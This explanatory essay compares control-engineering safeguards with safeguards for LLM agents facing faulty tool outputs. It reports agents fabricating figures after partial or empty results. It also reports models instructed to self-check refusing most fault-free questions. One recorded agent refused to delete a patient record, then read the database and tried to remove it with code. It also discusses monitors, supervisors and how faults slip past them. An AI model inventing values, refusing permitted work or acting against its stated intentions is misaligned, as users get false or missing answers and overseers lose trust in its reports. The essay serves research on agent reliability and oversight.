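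Many plants run a diagnostic program alongside the controller to raise an alarm when the readings no longer fit the model of the plant. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* tested an agent counterpart called the Monitor. In one part of the Monitor, a second language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, starts supervising the agent once an error has appeared and can send it up to five corrections per run. The other part checks the final answer, mainly with ordinary code. If the answer is a sum, average or count, the code recomputes it from the rows the agent retrieved. For other answers, the code looks for the stated values in the tool outputs. The second model then checks only whether the agent answered a different question from the one it was asked. If a check fails, the agent may revise its answer once.

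The researchers had first asked the second model directly whether an answer was fabricated. Of that version's 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of right ones. Evidently, a model that can't verify a number judges it poorly, even when it is stronger than the model it supervises.

| Outcome in runs with faults | No monitor | Full Monitor | Without the check for a changed question |
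|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 45.6% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Fabricated | 17.3% | 10.8% | 13.4% |
| Fabricated, partial data only | 38.3% | 32.1% | 40.7% |

The Monitor helped least with partial data, the fault that misled agents most. In 224 of the 324 runs with this fault, it never acted, because no error had appeared to trigger it. The check of the final answer didn't help much either. If a tool returns half the rows and the agent adds them up correctly, the recomputed total matches. The code compares the answer with the data the agent received, so it can't detect the missing rows, just as a balance check can't detect matching errors in two meters.

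Instructing agents never to invent values had similarly mixed results. It lowered the fabrication rate from 17.3% to 13.7% overall, but the rate on partial data rose from 38% to 40%. An agent that hasn't detected the missing rows has no cue to apply the instruction.

Some of the Monitor's benefit may come from coaching. The second model was stronger than all four agents, and the two weakest agents, both Llama models, gained the most correct answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 fabricated less often with the Monitor but also gave fewer correct answers. Supervision also added an average of 6.4 model calls per run, for agents that took about 11 steps.

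RITE's State Checker is closer to an instruction than to a monitor. It adds a step in which the same model assesses whether a tool result is trustworthy before using it. Zhang and colleagues tested it on three models, using half of the benchmark's cases for each. All three detected more silent faults and called the original tool again more often, but task success rose only modestly. GLM-5.2 more than tripled its rate of repeated calls. Claude Opus 4.8 detected more faults but completed no more tasks than it did without the State Checker.

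An agent can lose a correct value after finding it. In the main experiment, agents that noticed a fault completed the task in 38.7% of runs if they didn't call the tool again, and in 65.5% if they did, so about a third of the runs with a new call still failed. In one of these, the agent recovered the right timestamps and used them in its next request, but then redefined the period that the question was about and picked the wrong comment.

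A third design warns the agent and suggests alternatives. In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) attach a notice to any result that breaks a rule learned from earlier runs or derived from a public schema. The notice names the broken rule and lists other tools that could do the job, but the result stays in place and the agent decides what to do. These notices raised four models' completion rate on ToolMaze from 10.9% to 28.1%. Removing the list of tools eliminated the gain, while adding more detail about the fault made no measurable difference. The agents apparently benefited much more from the suggested tools than from the explanation of the fault.

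This fits Dip and colleagues' less favourable result on their count tasks, where 72.2% of answers were wrong with the method and 74.0% without it. A wrong count rarely breaks a learned rule, so few notices appeared, and the catalogue had no second tool that gave the right count. In Dip and colleagues' own runs on ToolMaze, where other tools often exist, the notices also outperformed a simple checklist, by 30.5% to 23.2%.

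Learned rules only catch faults that somebody has anticipated. Panthi and Abdelfattah tested their rules on faults from a published list of incidents and found that detection fell to 46% for faults the rules did not cover.

### Falling back to a safe state

When a boiler's cut-out trips, the burner shuts off. The building gets cold but the boiler isn't ruined, so engineers call this a safe state. For an agent that answers questions, the obvious equivalent is declining to answer.

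The tradeoff in abstaining can be measured by coverage, the share of questions that still get an answer, and risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. Dip and colleagues calculated both for a mixture of faulty and fault-free tasks. If a quarter of the tasks have a fault, SilentGuard answers 67% of all tasks, and 3.3% of its answers are wrong. Per 100 tasks, that is 67 answers, about 2 of them wrong, and 33 tasks left unanswered.

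| Safeguard | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68 | 22 | 10 |
| Judge with the extra queries, advising | 69 | 22 | 9 |
| SilentGuard | 65 | 2 | 33 |
| Automatic repair | 77 | 3 | 20 |

SilentGuard thus gives up about 3 right answers to avoid 20 wrong ones, which is worthwhile in almost any use. Most of the 2.2 wrong answers that remain are the agent's own mistakes, made while the API is working. Only about 0.4 come from the 25 faulted tasks, where the error rate is 1.7%.

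SilentGuard gives up more correct answers for each wrong one it prevents when the task and the faults change. Suppose a method's score is its right answers minus $\lambda$ times its wrong ones, where $\lambda$ is the harm of a wrong answer relative to the value of a right one. For faulted runs on the original count tasks, SilentGuard scores higher than an unguarded agent once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.2. When the agents had to list the matching records and the faults were new, SilentGuard cut wrong lists from 37.8% to 11.5%, but it also cut correct lists from 56.7% to 7.1%. It is then worth using only if a wrong list does at least 1.9 times as much harm as a right one does good, which is probably true of a list of patients with a dangerous allergy but not of a list of restaurants.

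The 25% fault rate is an assumption, and nobody knows the real rate. If faults are rare, the harness can't prevent many wrong answers, but every false alarm still deprives the user of a good answer.

Dip and colleagues told the three GPT-5.6 models to run the consistency check themselves and to abstain if it failed. Wrong answers fell to 4.5%, but the share of right answers on fault-free tasks also fell, from 92.1% to 20.4%, apparently because the models had become so cautious that they refused most questions. Process engineers know a similar problem with protective systems that shut a plant down for no reason. When the harness ran the same check, the models kept answering.

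A safe state also has to exist. A boiler can stay off until someone repairs it, but an aircraft in flight needs a way to keep flying with fewer instruments. An agent can safely abstain when asked how many records match. If it has cancelled a customer's old flight and then can't confirm the new booking, however, stopping leaves the customer without a seat. For such tasks, a designer would have to put the check before the cancellation or provide a way to undo it.

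### Replacing a bad reading with an estimate

Automatic repair looks best in the table above, with more right answers than any other method and almost as few wrong ones. Engineers use something like it when they need to keep a system running. If the tank's outflow meter fails, a program can calculate the outflow by subtracting the rise of 2 litres per minute from the inflow of 10, then give the controller the result, 8, in place of the bad reading.

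The counterpart for agents is Dip and colleagues' method of recounting by another route, which releases the new count if that route passes its own check. On the faults it was built for, 57.3% of the answers were right and 3.0% were wrong. On the six new fault types, it returned 79 right counts and 102 wrong ones, compared with 84 right and 132 wrong without any safeguard.

Worse, the harness had marked 49 of its wrong repairs as verified. Most came from the fault in which part of the database didn't respond, and the rest from the one that counted some records twice. Users have good reason to trust a count marked as verified, so a wrong one is more likely to mislead them than an unguarded wrong count, which comes with no guarantee. Dip and colleagues therefore left repair out of SilentGuard.

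The method carries over poorly to the database because all the counts come from the same server. In the tank, the substitute value comes from two other meters, which the broken meter doesn't make wrong. Suppose the server ignores the size filter and returns 120 for large red records, for red records that are not large, and for all red records. Subtracting the second count from the third, as an engineer would, gives 0 large red records instead of the true 30. The first two counts don't add up to the third, which proves that something is wrong, but the second and third are no more trustworthy than the first.

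An engineer can also estimate the substitute's accuracy from the noise of the two meters. If each meter has a standard deviation of 0.1 litres per minute and their noise is independent, the calculated outflow has a standard deviation of about 0.14 litres per minute. A recomputed count has no such error estimate, and is either exactly right or wrong by an unknown amount.

In *SilentProbe*, some agents invented figures after an empty result, and these were similar substitutes. One answer was that 5 to 7 million engineers work at US companies. That may be a reasonable rough guess, but a control engineer would have labelled it as an estimate.

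### Limiting actions whatever the reading

All these practices depend on detecting wrong values. Another approach accepts that some will get through and limits their effects. The best-known version in control engineering is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and others developed in the 1990s. Yu and colleagues describe it as a fast but unverified controller that runs the plant and a simpler, verified one that can override it when an action would be unsafe.

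For the tank, the unverified controller might be a program that predicts the neighbourhood's demand and opens the inlet accordingly. The verified controller can do little more than close the inlet. It takes over shortly before the water gets too high for closing the inlet to prevent an overflow. The designer has to prove only that the simple controller works, so she can make the other as complicated as she likes.

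Simplex can still fail because of a bad sensor, since the switch between the controllers depends on the measured water level. If the gauge is stuck at half full, the verified controller never takes over. An overflow pipe near the rim needs no gauge, because water drains through it once it reaches the height of the pipe.

Agents can have limits of both kinds. A rule that refunds may not exceed what the customer paid works like Simplex, because the harness must look up the payment, and that record may be wrong. A rule that no refund may exceed 100 euros works like the overflow pipe. This fixed limit stops the refund if a tool reports a payment of 900 euros instead of 90, but not if it reports 90 instead of 9. A fixed limit can therefore cap the loss from each action, but it doesn't make the action correct or help an agent that only answers questions.

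Yu and colleagues propose a supervisor that borrows from Simplex. It compares the agent's stated intentions with its tool calls, tracks the state of the task, and can end the run. In one failure they had recorded, an agent refused on ethical grounds to delete a patient's record, then read the database file and tried to run code that would remove the record. In a simulation on the recorded failures, the supervisor intercepted the violations and raised no false alarms on harmless runs.

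The trial is weak evidence that the safeguard works. A replayed agent can't react to being stopped, whereas a live one might try another approach, as agents did when the harness left a failed count visible. Only one of the four tasks, calculating an average profit, was harmless, so the lack of false alarms is little evidence that the safeguard avoids them. Above all, the trial doesn't measure tool faults, because the recorded failures came from the agents' own behaviour.

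Limits on an agent can also keep it from recovering from a fault. The study treats three identical calls in a row as a sign of a loop, but a supervisor that stopped every such run would cut off an agent that was sensibly retrying an overloaded server. The RetryRealistic test bed measures this effect more clearly. Its shell normally prevented agents from changing file permissions. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* lifted this restriction on tasks with a locked file, and DeepSeek-V4's share of correct answers rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. Many companies would still keep the restriction, since a file may be locked for a good reason.

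Which limits are justified depends on the action. Guidance from Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and researchers, lists three considerations: what is at stake, whether the action can be undone, and how much the agent is able to do. By this standard, transferring money or deleting a record justifies strict controls, while writing a draft that a person will read anyway hardly needs any. The three factors are based on judgement, not experiments, but they give a designer a place to start when no check on the data exists.

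### Analysing mistaken pictures of the world

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding such limits systematically. Unlike traditional analysis, which starts from parts that break, STPA starts from the observation that accidents also happen when every part works as designed but a controller, human or automatic, has an inaccurate model of the process it controls.

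The analysis has four steps:

1. List the losses to be prevented and the hazardous states that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, with every controller, its commands and the feedback it receives.
3. For each command, find the circumstances in which it would be dangerous to give it, to leave it out, to give it at the wrong time, or to stop it too soon or too late.
4. Work out how the controller could come to do this, including how it could come to believe something false.

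STPA suits the crash near Perpignan well, because the crew relied on a protection that two frozen sensors had disabled. An analyst would ask how the crew could believe the protection was working when it wasn't, and how they could find out before relying on it. She wouldn't need to predict the water in the sensors to ask this.

The same analysis applies to the lost files in the Gemini case. The dangerous command is a move into a folder that doesn't exist, and the analyst would ask why the agent might believe the folder exists. There are several possible reasons, but requiring the harness to confirm that the folder exists before any move addresses them all.

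STPA is attractive for tools whose outputs can't be checked against an equation, because it needs no model of a correct result. It also needs no failure rates, which engineers couldn't supply for APIs.

Agents make the analysis harder in two ways. An engineer can identify the variables a conventional controller uses to represent the plant and go through them one by one. An agent's representation is spread over its text and its activations, so the analyst can only guess which false beliefs are possible. The third step also assumes a list of commands. Such a list is manageable for an agent that can book, change and cancel flights, but an agent with a code runner can give almost any command, so the analyst would first have to restrict the commands available to it.

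None of the trials of SilentGuard, the Monitor, the State Checker or Outcome Monitors involved a hazard analysis, so they don't show whether one would reduce the harm from wrong tool results. To measure that, several teams would have to build agents for the same task, some using hazard analysis and some not, and then test all the agents on the same faults.
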